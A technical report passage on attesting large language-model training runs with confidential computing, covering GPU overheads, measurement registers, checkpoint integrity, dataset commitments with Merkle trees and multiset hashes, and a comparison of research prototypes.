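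Large language models are at the favourable end of this range. A batch of four million tokens is about 16 MB at four bytes per token, but processing it with a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than a million trillion operations. Reading the training text should therefore add almost no training time, unless the software also keeps weights or other working data in CPU memory and moves them back and forth.

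The best-known low figures for the slowdown come from inference tests. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) reports that single H100s and H200s lost less than 9% of their throughput when running trained models. On the H100, the loss was close to zero for the largest model, at 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance on an eight-GPU B300 server, and its detailed results show throughput losses of 1 to 7.5%. Those results are also for inference, and NVIDIA published no training results with them. Inference doesn't compute gradients or update weights, so these figures are not a sound basis for planning a training run.

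### What this means for a 60-day run

A 13% increase in step time adds 7.8 days to a training run that would normally take 60 days. The table shows the same calculation for the other measurements.

| Measurement | Increase in time | Length of a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, eight B200s | 11% | 67 days |
| Dense model in bf16, eight B200s | 13% | 68 days |
| Full fine-tuning, eight H200s | 22% | 73 days |
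| Dense model in FP8, eight B200s | 24% | 74 days |
| Full fine-tuning, eight B300s | 27% | 76 days |

On the example cluster of 2,048 GPUs, 7.8 days is about 383,000 GPU-hours. To finish on time, a trainer would need about 289 servers instead of 256, assuming the work divides perfectly. That is expensive but not prohibitive. By comparison, Donaghy and colleagues' bit-identical training was about five times slower than training with ordinary software.

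These figures assume that the slowdown measured inside one server applies to the whole cluster. Nobody has published a test of that assumption. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, sending gradients through the CPUs could more than double the step time, a far larger slowdown than the 13%. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they didn't test this.

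The transfer speed in that example may be somewhat low. Programs usually lock, or "pin", the CPU memory they use for transfers because this is faster. But in CC mode on a B300, Verma and Drean found that ordinary memory was faster, transferring data to the GPU at 15 GB/s compared with 4 to 11 GB/s for pinned memory. A trainer could try ordinary memory for gradients too, although this result covers only transfers to the GPU and does not include a network.

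The published tests are also far too short to show how CC mode behaves over two months. They measure steady training and leave out the time lost when a cluster stops and restarts. In CC mode, every restart includes new attestation, and exhausted message numbers may force extra restarts. The total time lost depends on how often the cluster restarts and how quickly the trainer's software recovers.

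Repeated attestation is another gap. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, but a verifier might want new reports throughout the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that an Intel CPU and one H100 together took about a second to produce their evidence. If a Hopper node produced its 13 reports one after another every hour, at a second each, it would spend about 0.4% of its time on them, or about five hours in 60 days.

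That estimate covers only producing the reports. It leaves out checking them, signing a manifest across 256 nodes and any disturbance to the GPUs during training. Delays on individual nodes could also add up, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. If the nodes paused for their reports at different times, the whole cluster would stop for each of them, so the software would have to schedule the reports for the same time or produce them in the background.

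## From a measured boot image to the training code that ran

To support the claim that a node ran the training code C, the CPU's report has to link the firmware to the Python script and its settings through a chain of hashes. On ordinary cloud machines, this chain ends well before the script.

### Which register covers which layer

Intel TDX gives each CVM a launch register, MRTD, and four runtime registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. MRTD holds a hash of what the hypervisor loads at launch, mainly the virtual firmware, which is the first program to run in the CVM. Software inside the CVM can then add entries to the runtime registers but cannot overwrite them, because each new value is a hash of the old value joined to the new entry:

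new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ entry)

Removing or reordering an entry would change the final value. The CVM also keeps a readable list of the entries, called an event log. The verifier repeats the calculation from this log and checks that the result matches the register.

AMD SEV-SNP has a single launch digest. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that AMD's security processor updates it in the same way for every memory page the hypervisor loads before the CVM starts. The digest does not change after that, so later software has to put its hashes in the part of the attestation report that guest software can fill.

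The table lists the layers of a training job from the bottom up. The first four rows of the TDX column use the layout in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

| Layer | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware settings | RTMR[0] | Only if part of the launch memory |
| Boot loader | RTMR[1] | Not by default |
| Kernel and its command line | RTMR[2] | Launch digest, with modified firmware |
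| System disk, including the GPU driver | Through a hash on the command line | The same |
| Container image, with Python packages and training script | Through a policy whose hash is in MRCONFIGID | Through a policy whose hash is in HOST_DATA |
| Training configuration | In the policy, the container image or RTMR[3] | In the policy, the container image or the software-supplied field |

The last three rows depend on how the trainer builds the system. Providers also use the TDX registers differently. According to Phala's *Attestation fields*, Phala's systems record the kernel in RTMR[1] and the application in RTMR[3], while Google leaves RTMR[3] for users to define. A verifier therefore needs to know what the provider records in each register, as well as the register values.

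AMD's SEV measurement originally covered the firmware but not the kernel. KVM Forum's *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* describes how a host could therefore start a CVM with a malicious kernel. The processor measured the approved firmware, the owner accepted the measurement, and the firmware then loaded the malicious kernel. The solution was to add hashes of the kernel, its command line and the initial RAM disk (a small file system that Linux uses while starting) to the memory that the processor measures. The firmware stops the boot if any of the three does not match its hash.

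Wilke and Scopelliti (2024) built open-source tools for this method, called *SNPGuard*, but found that the large public clouds did not let customers install the modified firmware it needs. On Google's AMD machines, the digest covers the firmware and the starting state of each virtual CPU. A virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, records the later layers. A verifier who distrusts the trainer but trusts Google might accept that record. If the trainer owns the machines, the verifier needs the modified firmware.

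The GPU driver appears twice in the evidence, once as part of the system disk and once in the GPU's own report. But the GPU's report does not cover the programs that the training job sends to the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who takes over the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

### What can change after boot

A trainer with a login can run different code on a machine that started correctly. Wilke and Scopelliti's system generates new SSH keys at each boot so that the CVM's owner, such as a hospital renting a server, can connect securely. A dishonest trainer with that login could copy the training script to a writable directory, edit it and run the edited version. The next attestation report would show the same launch digest.

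Python can also load new code without anyone logging in. It reads source files while a program is running, and a script can download text and execute it. Some PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can execute code when a program loads the file. None of this changes the hash of the Python interpreter.

Changing the configuration, such as the learning rate, data folder or random seed, changes the weights that the same script produces.

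One partial remedy is Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files before programs read or execute them. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a version that adds these hashes to a TDX runtime register. With a suitable policy, it would record an edited script, but it would miss code that Python received over the network and never saved as a file. The order in which programs open files can vary from one start to the next, so the register has no single expected value and the verifier has to judge every entry in the log. Intel warned that standard Linux might not adopt its changes.

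### Locking the software

A trainer can avoid most of this by building a machine whose software nobody can change after it boots. A Linux tool called dm-verity hashes each block of the system disk, then combines the hashes in a tree until a single root hash remains. Wilke and Scopelliti put the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch digest already covers. Linux checks each block as it reads it and halts if the block has changed. The disk must be read-only, so programs write their temporary files to the CVM's protected memory.

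The training script usually comes in a container image together with Python and its libraries. Engineers often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", which can later point to a different image. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that version 0.21.0 of Trustee, the open-source software it uses to check evidence, comes with a start-up file that fetches the "latest" images, which do not match that version. A verifier should require the image's digest, which identifies its exact contents.

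A separate policy can specify the digest, so the trainer doesn't have to rebuild the CVM for each job. In a method described in slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the hypervisor supplies a hash of the policy at launch, and the CPU includes it in the hardware report. Software in the CVM then checks that the policy it received has that hash. This prevents the host from running one policy while the report contains the hash of another, though the host can still choose a bad policy.

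Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes an implementation in Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers. A Contrast policy fixes the container image and its command-line arguments. It also forbids extra environment variables (named settings a program reads when it starts) and extra processes in the container. But the host can leave out a container or an environment variable, and Contrast does not check the contents of attached storage volumes.

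Suppose the training program encrypts traffic between nodes only if a variable called ENCRYPT equals 1. If the host omitted the variable, the program would still start normally with an approved policy hash, but it would send gradients unencrypted. The program should therefore stop if a setting is missing. A safer choice is to keep the complete configuration inside the container image, so that the image digest covers it. Alternatively, the program can hash the settings it has read and add the result to RTMR[3] or to the next AMD report.

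The policy must also block interactive access. Administrators can normally open a shell in a running container with one command from the host. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* calls the default policy "permissive" and recommends one that refuses such commands, requests to read the program's output and attempts to replace the policy. Reading the output threatens secrecy but does not alter the training, so a trainer could allow it in order to monitor the model's error without weakening the evidence.

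Edgeless Systems tells customers to generate the policy on a machine they trust. The verifier cannot rely on the trainer's machine, so it must read the policy or regenerate it from the published job description.

The verifier must also be able to connect each hash to source code. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. The verifier can then rebuild the image and calculate what the registers should contain. virtee's *tdx-measure* does this calculation, and its developers have validated it with Ubuntu 25.04. The verifier cannot do the same for the GPU's firmware, because Nvidia keeps most of that code closed.

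Checking signatures instead of hashes would be easier but weaker. Intel's verification service can accept a kernel with either an approved signature or an approved hash. If the trainer holds the signing key, a signature check accepts any kernel the trainer signs.

### Software outside the protected environment

Much of the cluster's software still runs outside the CVMs, under the operator's control.

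| Component | What the operator can do with it | Can it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Delay, crash or refuse to start a CVM | Not directly, if the verifier checks the boot measurements |
| Job scheduler | Choose the servers, pass settings, leave out containers | Yes, through settings that nobody measured |
| Storage | Return altered, old or missing files | Yes, unless the training program checks them |
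| Fabric Manager, when it runs on the host | Configure the routes between GPUs | Only if NVLink traffic lacks authentication |

Stopping a run is a risk because the trainer can discard stretches of training when restarting it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who deliberately crashes a system to force it back to an earlier state.

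### Replacing a failed node

Large runs stop often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of Solar Open on 63 servers with eight B200s each. Over 73 days there were 224 multi-node training sessions, about three a day. If all 63 servers had joined every session and each had produced nine reports per session, the verifier would have received about 127,000 reports. Failures also concentrate on a few bad machines. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from sessions.

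Suppose one of the 256 nodes in the earlier example loses a GPU at step 10,437, and the cluster last saved a checkpoint (a copy of its state) at step 10,400.

1. The other GPUs wait for data that never arrives, and the software stops the job.
2. The scheduler excludes the failed server and starts the same container on a spare one. *MoFa* (2025) describes this kind of recovery, which moves only the faulty part of the job.
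3. The new server boots, creates a key pair and produces its reports. The other nodes check them before they exchange any data with it.
4. The nodes sign a new cluster manifest.
5. Each node reads its part of the checkpoint from shared storage and checks it.
6. Training resumes, and the cluster repeats steps 10,401 to 10,437.

In the manifest scheme described earlier, the nodes sign a closing record when they stop. A node that crashes cannot do this, so all the nodes need to sign a record every time they save.

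Attesting the new server should add little to the delay. Thirteen reports at one second each would take 13 seconds, whereas *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs.

Some trainers also change the program during the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that months-long training involves continuous updates to data and algorithms, and that ByteDance installs some of these updates without rebuilding the running environment. A locked image rules out such in-place updates. The trainer would have to stop, publish the new program and resume with a new manifest. The claim would then be that program C₁ ran up to some step and C₂ ran after it, and the verifier would have to read both.

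### Altered and old checkpoints

A checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 14 bytes per parameter in a common training setup, or 980 GB. That is about 3.8 GB for each of 256 nodes.

The files that a training run saves to disk, including its weights, leave the protected environment. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that a confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects data only while it is in use, and that the operator can read, corrupt or replay anything on disk. A dishonest trainer could therefore replace the saved weights with weights trained on undeclared data.

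An authentication tag reveals a swapped checkpoint file only if the trainer does not have the key. In CVM-Store the user supplies the key, which makes sense when the user is a customer who distrusts the cloud company. But a trainer who supplied the key could make a valid tag for any file. To witness a training run, each node should instead sign its part of the checkpoint with the private key it created inside the CVM. If the node fails, that private key is lost, but the old manifest still lists the public key, so the replacement node can check the signature.

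A genuine signature does not show that a checkpoint is the latest one. Suppose the storage system returns the file from step 9,000 to one node and the files from step 10,400 to the other 255. If the nodes have split the weights evenly, 1/256 of the model is 1,400 steps out of date, and training continues from a state that never existed. The nodes can detect this by comparing the step numbers in their signed files. But if every node receives its file from step 9,000, the numbers match and the cluster loses 1,400 steps without detecting it.

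The solution is a counter that can only increase, held somewhere the operator cannot reset it. Checkpoint number 104 would work like this:

1. The nodes write the checkpoint, with the number 104 inside the signed data, and keep number 103.
2. They ask the counter service to move from 103 to 104.
3. Once the service confirms, they may delete number 103.
4. After a restart, they ask the service for the current value and accept only the checkpoint with that number.

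If the cluster crashes between the first two steps, the counter is still at 103. The nodes then discard number 104 and reload number 103, losing one interval of training. Sommer and colleagues' key-value store likewise discards entries numbered above the last confirmed value.

Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP has such a counter in hardware. Burke and colleagues list a TPM, a separate hardware security module and an outside service as alternatives. Sommer and colleagues cite delays of 60 to 250 milliseconds for counters on Intel's older SGX technology, and those counters can wear out within days. These limits are serious for a busy database but would hardly affect a training run that saves every few minutes. Who runs the counter matters more. Sommer and colleagues assume that the service is trustworthy, so the trainer must not operate it. The outside append-only log from the manifest scheme could serve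 as the counter, with its latest entry as the current value.

Checking the files takes little time. Sommer and colleagues measured about 1 GB/s for SHA-256 inside a CVM, so a node could hash its 3.8 GB in about four seconds. Their complete storage system came within about 1% of the disk's normal speed when writing large files and within 1 to 19% when reading them. They tested it with local disks, whereas large clusters usually save checkpoints to shared storage.

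A simple counter would also block honest engineers, who sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint because the model's error jumped and did not recover. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows such returns but requires someone to declare them. It checks each request against a policy, records it in a tamper-evident log and includes it in the next signed state. If Rebound were applied to training, checkpoint 105 could be a declared copy of checkpoint 90. The verifier would see that the run went back 14 checkpoints and could ask why. Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, not on model training, and it added less than a second to simple builds.

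### Nvidia's Confidential Containers

Nvidia's reference architecture for Confidential Containers combines many of these parts. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* dates the architecture's first general release, version 1.0.0, to May 2026. The architecture builds on Kubernetes, the standard software for scheduling containers across a cluster. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, which normally share the host's kernel. Software called Kata Containers instead gives each pod its own CVM.

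The CVM starts from a minimal system image built by Nvidia, with a kernel that supports dm-verity. It downloads and unpacks the container image inside its protected memory, so the host never handles the unpacked files. A program called the Kata agent enforces the policy on what the host may request. Trustee checks the CPU and GPU evidence and releases decryption keys if both pass.

This covers the lower layers well but leaves the upper ones to the trainer. NVIDIA warns that settings passed through Kubernetes are untrusted unless Trustee delivers them as sealed secrets, and that a host can manipulate the program's volumes to expose it to malicious storage. A training job normally receives its configuration, data and checkpoints through these channels. The trainer also has to attach the agent's policy to the job; otherwise the attestation does not cover what the host may request.

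An early-access version supported only Hopper GPUs with AMD processors. According to NVIDIA's release notes, later versions added support for Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs, including the B300. NVIDIA also lists direct transfers between PCIe devices as unsupported, because the Linux component that manages device access cannot yet set them up. With this software, a network card could not read GPU memory directly even if the GPU allowed it.

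Nvidia describes the architecture as running inference in a pod inside one CVM. Its documents don't explain how to join pods on several servers into one attested training job. A trainer could start 256 such pods and get valid evidence from each, but would have to add the manifest, the encrypted channels and the checkpoint checks.

Contrast already does part of this work through a program called the Coordinator, which holds a list of approved policies, checks each pod's report and gives a certificate to every pod that matches. Pods can then recognise one another by their certificates. But the list contains policies, not individual machines, so a 257th server running the same approved pod could apparently get a certificate too. The training program would still have to check which servers belong to the run.

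## Prototypes that attest training, and how they tie in the data

Researchers have built at least seven systems that produce signed evidence about a model's training or its data. Only VerifiableFL trained one model across several machines. It used four GPUs, which shared their results ten times during the job instead of at every step. The others trained on a single machine, or certified datasets and finished models without training anything.

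### Prototypes on one machine

Graphcore made the first AI accelerator with confidential computing. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, a set of experimental circuits in Graphcore's GC200 chip, which went into manufacture in 2020. ITX does not need a TEE in the CPU. A compiler turns the whole training job into fixed programs for the chip's 1,472 cores and schedules every data transfer in advance, so the host only has to supply encrypted data on request. By contrast, an Nvidia GPU takes commands from its driver throughout the job, so a verifier has to trust the driver and the rest of the software in the CVM.

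A security chip on the Graphcore board signs a report containing the hash of the job's description, the identities of the organisations supplying data, and a counter that distinguishes a new job from one resumed at a checkpoint. Vaswani and colleagues tested the system by training three image classifiers on 60,000 tiny pictures. The smallest model took 58% longer to train in confidential mode and the largest 3% longer. Encryption during the job caused only 4% of the extra time, and nearly all the rest came from starting and ending the protected session, which would be negligible in a run lasting weeks. But the prototype used one chip and could not yet resume from a checkpoint. The links between chips were unencrypted, and the start-up program did not hash the training program after decrypting it.

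Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, uses Intel's older SGX technology and no GPU. Its models range from an income classifier with 12,290 parameters to a face classifier with 14.7 million. Separate protected programs sign statements about the dataset, the training, the model's accuracy and its individual answers, and a verifier can connect the statements through their hashes. For example, one statement might give the proportion of women in dataset X, another might show that model Y was trained on X, and a third might give Y's accuracy on a specific test.

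Chantasantitam and colleagues extended this approach to a GPU in PAL\*M, which runs on an Intel TDX machine with one H100. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned three newer models, the largest with 8 billion. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to check how the machine produces its evidence. In their proof they treated one CVM and one GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not cover messages between servers.

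Spoczynski and colleagues used their system, Atlas, to fine-tune the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, the overhead was below 8%. Its protected environment covers the CPU but no accelerator. They list multi-node training as future work because it would need new protocols to check the messages between nodes and keep the nodes' states consistent.

AICert is a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the company Mithril Security. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that it uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the boot software, the training settings, the data and the final weights. A TPM doesn't stop the host from accessing a program's memory, so a verifier would have to trust the cloud company not to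 interfere. AICert works only for fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. As of 2024, nobody had audited it or tested its robustness.

Another design uses ordinary GPUs without trusting them. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a TEE holds the weights and sends them to the GPU at each step. It checks the gradients that come back and attaches a certificate to the final model.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a general certification service from Nokia Bell Labs. A small controller program in an SGX environment starts a CVM with an H100, which only the controller can administer. The CVM has no network access and runs a published program on a customer's files. The controller then signs the hashes of the program, the inputs and the outputs. The paper's twelve examples cover six datasets, three models and three pieces of software, but no training runs. CACTEE could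 therefore certify the data before a run and test the model afterwards, but nobody has shown it certifying the training itself.

### Training across several machines

Guo and colleagues ran VerifiableFL on Azure with four CVMs, each with one H100. Each CVM trained its own copy of GPT-2 on a quarter of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Other CVMs added noise to the results to protect privacy, averaged them and sent out the new model. After each task, the machine signed hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. The GPT-2 job lost less than 10% of its speed compared with ordinary virtual machines. In CVMs without the signed hashes, it lost up to 4%.

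The full design needs changes to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues could not make, so they used a virtual TPM inside each CVM to sign the records. This provided weaker security than the full design would.

| System | Protected hardware | Models trained | What the evidence connects | Extra time | Several nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITX | One Graphcore chip | Small image classifiers | Job description and data suppliers | 3 to 58% | No |
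| Laminator | Intel SGX CPU | Up to 14.7 million parameters | Data, settings and weights | Time to hash and sign | No |
| AICert | TPM with ordinary GPU | Fine-tuning only | Code, data and weights | Not reported | Not shown |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and one H100 | GPT-2; fine-tuning up to 8 billion parameters | Data, settings and weights | Up to 6% in training | No |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | Fine-tuning of BERT and a ranking model | Steps from data to deployment | Under 8% | Future work |
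| CACTEE | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and one H100 | None | A program, its inputs and its results | No training test | No |
| VerifiableFL | AMD SEV-SNP and four H100s | GPT-2 and smaller models | Every task in every round | Under 12% | Yes |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Chantasantitam and colleagues compare PAL\*M with the same job on a machine that already has confidential computing on, so their figure includes only the overhead of hashing and attestation. The figures for ITX and VerifiableFL also include the overhead of the protected environment.

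Checking VerifiableFL's records would take little compute even for a much larger run. Guo and colleagues generated 162 MB of artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, and an ordinary virtual machine verified them in 19 seconds. A run with 256 nodes and 100,000 steps would have 256 times as many records. At the same rate, they would take about 82 minutes to check and fill about 41 GB.

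Producing the signed hashes would be much harder. In Guo and colleagues' test, hashing one gigabyte inside a CVM took 0.69 seconds. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the eight GPUs of a node together send about 280 GB of gradients at every update. At that rate, one CPU core would need more than three minutes to hash them, while the computation for a step takes a few seconds. For a large run, the cluster manifest and attested channels described earlier are more practical, because they don't need a signed hash of every exchange.

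VerifiableFL extends NVFlare, NVIDIA's federated learning software, which has its own simpler check. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, each participant obtains a signed token describing its GPU, driver and firmware when it starts. Before a job begins, the server checks the tokens and passes them to the participants, who can refuse to join if another machine doesn't meet their policy. This helps establish which machines took part, but the tokens contain nothing about the training data.

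### Committing to a dataset with a Merkle tree

A trainer can commit to a dataset by hashing all of it in one pass. But anyone who later wanted to check a single file against that hash would need the entire dataset, which may be tens of terabytes. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer hashes each part separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains.

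Suppose that a dataset consists of eight files, or shards. A real tree would use a function such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic short, let each shard have a hash between 0 and 100, and combine a left value *L* and a right value *R* by this rule:

parent = remainder when 3*L* + 7*R* is divided by 101

| Level | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Shards 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 78, 23, 56, 89, 34, 67 |
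| Pairs of shards | 48, 92, 84, 66 |
| Groups of four | 81, 7 |
| Root | 90 |

The trainer publishes the root, 90. Later, the trainer gives an auditor shard 6 and three values from the tree (56, 66 and 81) so that the auditor can check whether the shard belongs to the committed dataset.

1. The auditor hashes shard 6 and gets 89. Shard 5, to its left, has the hash 56. The sum 3 × 56 + 7 × 89 is 791, which leaves a remainder of 84.
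2. The pair to the right has the value 66. The sum 3 × 84 + 7 × 66 is 714, which leaves 7.
3. The group to the left has the value 81. The sum 3 × 81 + 7 × 7 is 292, which leaves 90, the published root.

If the trainer had altered shard 6 so that its hash was 88, the same steps would have given 77, 87 and 44. The check also confirms the shard's position, because the rule treats left and right differently. Unlike SHA-256, this toy rule would be easy to cheat, since anyone can find other numbers that lead to 90.

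The proof stays short as the dataset grows, because doubling the number of shards adds only one value. For about a million shards, the auditor needs 20 values of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

VerifiableFL puts the training data on a read-only disk and protects it with dm-verity, the Merkle-tree tool that can also protect a CVM's system disk. The signed record contains the tree's root hash combined with a random number, so an outsider can't confirm a guess at the dataset by hashing it and comparing the results.

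Checking each block cut sequential read speed by 62%. Guo and colleagues' disk could read up to 200 MB per second, so that leaves about 76 MB per second. Training a language model needs far less, since each of 256 nodes would read only about 63 KB of a 16 MB batch. The slowdown could matter more for a model trained on video.

The root covers everything on the disk, whether or not the program read it. A trainer could save money by training on half the data and still present the same root. To rule this out, the verifier has to read the training program and its configuration and work out which data the program would have used.

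### Reading records in random order

PAL\*M hashes the records that the program actually reads. If the dataset fits in the CVM's memory, the software hashes it once as it loads, and the host cannot change it afterwards. But training sets are often too large for that, so the software leaves them on disk and fetches each record when it needs it, usually in random order. A dishonest host could then supply the right data for hashing and different data for training.

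The software must therefore hash each record as it reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order of the records, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The software turns each record into a large number and multiplies these numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

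Suppose the prime is 101 and three records have the values 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. Reading the records in a different order gives the same product. If the host replaces the record valued 11 with one valued 12, the product is 420 and the remainder is 16. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a different set of records with the same remainder.

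The software also joins each record to its index number before hashing it. If the program asks for record 2 and the host returns record 9, the software hashes the text of record 9 with the number 2. That combination is not in the original dataset, so the final value is wrong.

The multiset hash does not show the order in which the program requested the records. The claim about the whole run specifies that order, so the verifier has to derive it from the measured program and its random seed. With the multiset hash, a false record also goes undetected until someone compares the final value, which could be weeks after the program read the record. A Merkle tree lets the software reject a false record immediately.

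A multiset hash suits a run on many nodes because the nodes' results are easy to combine. If one node reads the records with values 5 and 7, its result is 35. If another reads the record with value 11, its result is 11, and 35 × 11 again leaves a remainder of 82. After a failure, the nodes would have to restore the running product along with the weights, or the records from repeated steps would count twice.

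The table gives Chantasantitam and colleagues' times for data kept on disk. BookCorpus is a collection of unpublished novels.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Preprocessing 1/100 of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Calculating statistics on all of BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

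They report smaller percentages, such as 38% for preprocessing, because they divide the extra time by the longer total. Hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record in every task. This is a small percentage increase for training, which does a lot of computing on each record, but a much larger one for preprocessing. When they trained GPT-2 with the dataset in memory, the time increased by only about 0.01%, but the data took up 2.74 GB of memory instead of 0.04 GB.

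In the 256-node example, a batch of four million tokens might contain about 1,000 records of 4,096 tokens each, or four per node. Hashing its four records would take each node about 10 milliseconds per step if the time per record stayed the same. The time needed for multiset hashing is therefore not a serious obstacle to attesting a large training run.

### From raw documents to training batches

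Before training a model on text, developers remove unwanted documents, convert the rest into tokens, join the tokens into sequences of equal length and shuffle the sequences. The training program reads the resulting files rather than the original documents, so a hash taken when training starts covers only those files.

Suppose a trainer names a public archive of web pages, R, as its source and says it removed abusive pages and trained on everything else. After the filtering, it secretly added 10,000 documents of its own. The signed training record contains the hash of the final shuffled file, U, and the training evidence is genuine because the run did use U. A verifier can download R and hash it, but comparing that hash with the hash of U won't reveal the added documents.

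The verifier needs a signed record for each step:

| Step | Input | What the record must also cover | Output | What the trainer could do without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Raw documents, R | Filter program, word lists, classifier weights | Kept documents, K | Skip the filter, or remove documents it should have kept |
| Tokenise | K | Tokenizer and sequence length | Token file, T | Add documents after the filter |
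| Shuffle | T | Program and random seed | Training file, U | Drop or repeat sequences, or choose a harmful order |
| Train | U | Everything in the claim about the run | Weights | Train on other data |

The output hash in each row must equal the input hash in the next. If the tokenising record is missing, the verifier can trace U back to T but cannot connect T to the filtered documents. Someone with access to T could turn the tokens back into text and read it, which would reveal added documents but not what the trainer had removed.

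Some filters complicate the records. Removing duplicates, for example, means comparing documents across the whole collection, so the record for one output shard may need to include the hashes of every input shard.

Several of the prototypes can link a record to the records for its inputs. Guo and colleagues used a small classifier to remove toxic text from each participant's data before training, which took 257 seconds per participant and added 2% to the time for the GPT-2 job. An auditor can check that the dataset commitment in the training record matches the one the filter produced, without seeing the text. In Atlas, each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the model. Akkus and Rimac's certificates can also include the certificates of their inputs.

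Chantasantitam and colleagues also defined a record for preprocessing, but their experiments did not link it to a training run. They attested the preprocessing of one hundredth of BookCorpus, then trained GPT-2 on the full collection. At the same speed, attested preprocessing of the full collection would have taken about 10.5 hours instead of 6.6. A trainer would need to do this only once per dataset version and could reuse the result in later runs.

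PAL\*M also has to connect two kinds of hash. A dataset's publisher usually gives an ordinary hash, while the training record may contain a multiset hash. PAL\*M can read the dataset, calculate both hashes and sign a statement that they belong to the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus.

ITX's evidence begins later, when the attested job starts. By then, each data supplier has already prepared and encrypted its data on its own machines, and the other participants have to trust that it did so correctly.

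Even a complete chain needs a starting point. Anyone can check R if it is a public archive with a published hash, but if the trainer collected R itself, the first record shows only that the filter received those files. A trainer that prepared its data over several months on ordinary machines would have no signed records for that work. If it had kept the raw documents, it could publish the final versions of its programs and rerun them inside CVMs.

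### What a matching hash proves

A complete chain shows that specific programs turned specific files into training data and that the run used that data. It does not show that the trainer had a right to the files or that their contents match their description. If a trainer labels a folder "licensed news articles", a hash identifies the folder's exact contents but does not verify that they are news articles or that they are licensed.

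AICert can confirm which dataset the trainer used, but someone would still have to examine the dataset to find out whether it contained copyrighted or poisoned data. (Poisoned data is data that someone has altered to make the model misbehave.) Aguirre and Millet overlook this distinction when they write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. They also say that AICert does not yet address detecting poisoned data.

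A TEE can attest any property that a program can calculate. Akkus and Rimac certified a count of the licences attached to Rust and Swift code in a large public dataset, which took nearly three hours. A buyer could rely on that count without rerunning the program. But the count covers the licences listed in the dataset, and does not establish whether the person who uploaded a file had permission to license it.

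Duddu and colleagues add certificates from outside organisations for facts like these. A research institute might sign a statement that the dataset with a given hash is the standard version of a well-known test, or a publisher might sign one confirming that it licensed a collection to the trainer. Hardware attestation can then connect the certified files to the model. The verifier has to trust the chip maker and also the outside organisation, including the checks it made before signing.

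It is also hard to establish that a dataset is complete. A hospital may promise to train on all of its patient records but leave out the expensive or embarrassing ones before it commits to the dataset's hash. The hash will still match, because the trainer did use every file in the smaller set. To detect the omission, the verifier would need to learn how many records should exist from another source, such as the hospital's billing system.

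Showing that a dataset includes a document is easier than showing that it does not. A novelist can prove that her book was in the training data with only the book and a short Merkle proof. An ordinary Merkle tree does not help her prove that the book was absent, because it could be in any shard she has not seen.

One solution is to build a tree with one entry per document, sorted by hash. If the tree has entries for the hashes 45 and 56, the trainer can show that a document with the hash 50 is absent by proving that these two entries are next to each other. An attested program would have to build the tree, because the argument fails if the entries are out of order.

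This shows only that an exact copy is absent. Changing one comma gives the book a different hash, and the dataset might contain the book in ten separate pieces. A better test is an attested program that searches the whole dataset for passages similar to the book and signs the result. The trainer would not have to reveal the data, and the novelist would need to trust the search program instead of the trainer.

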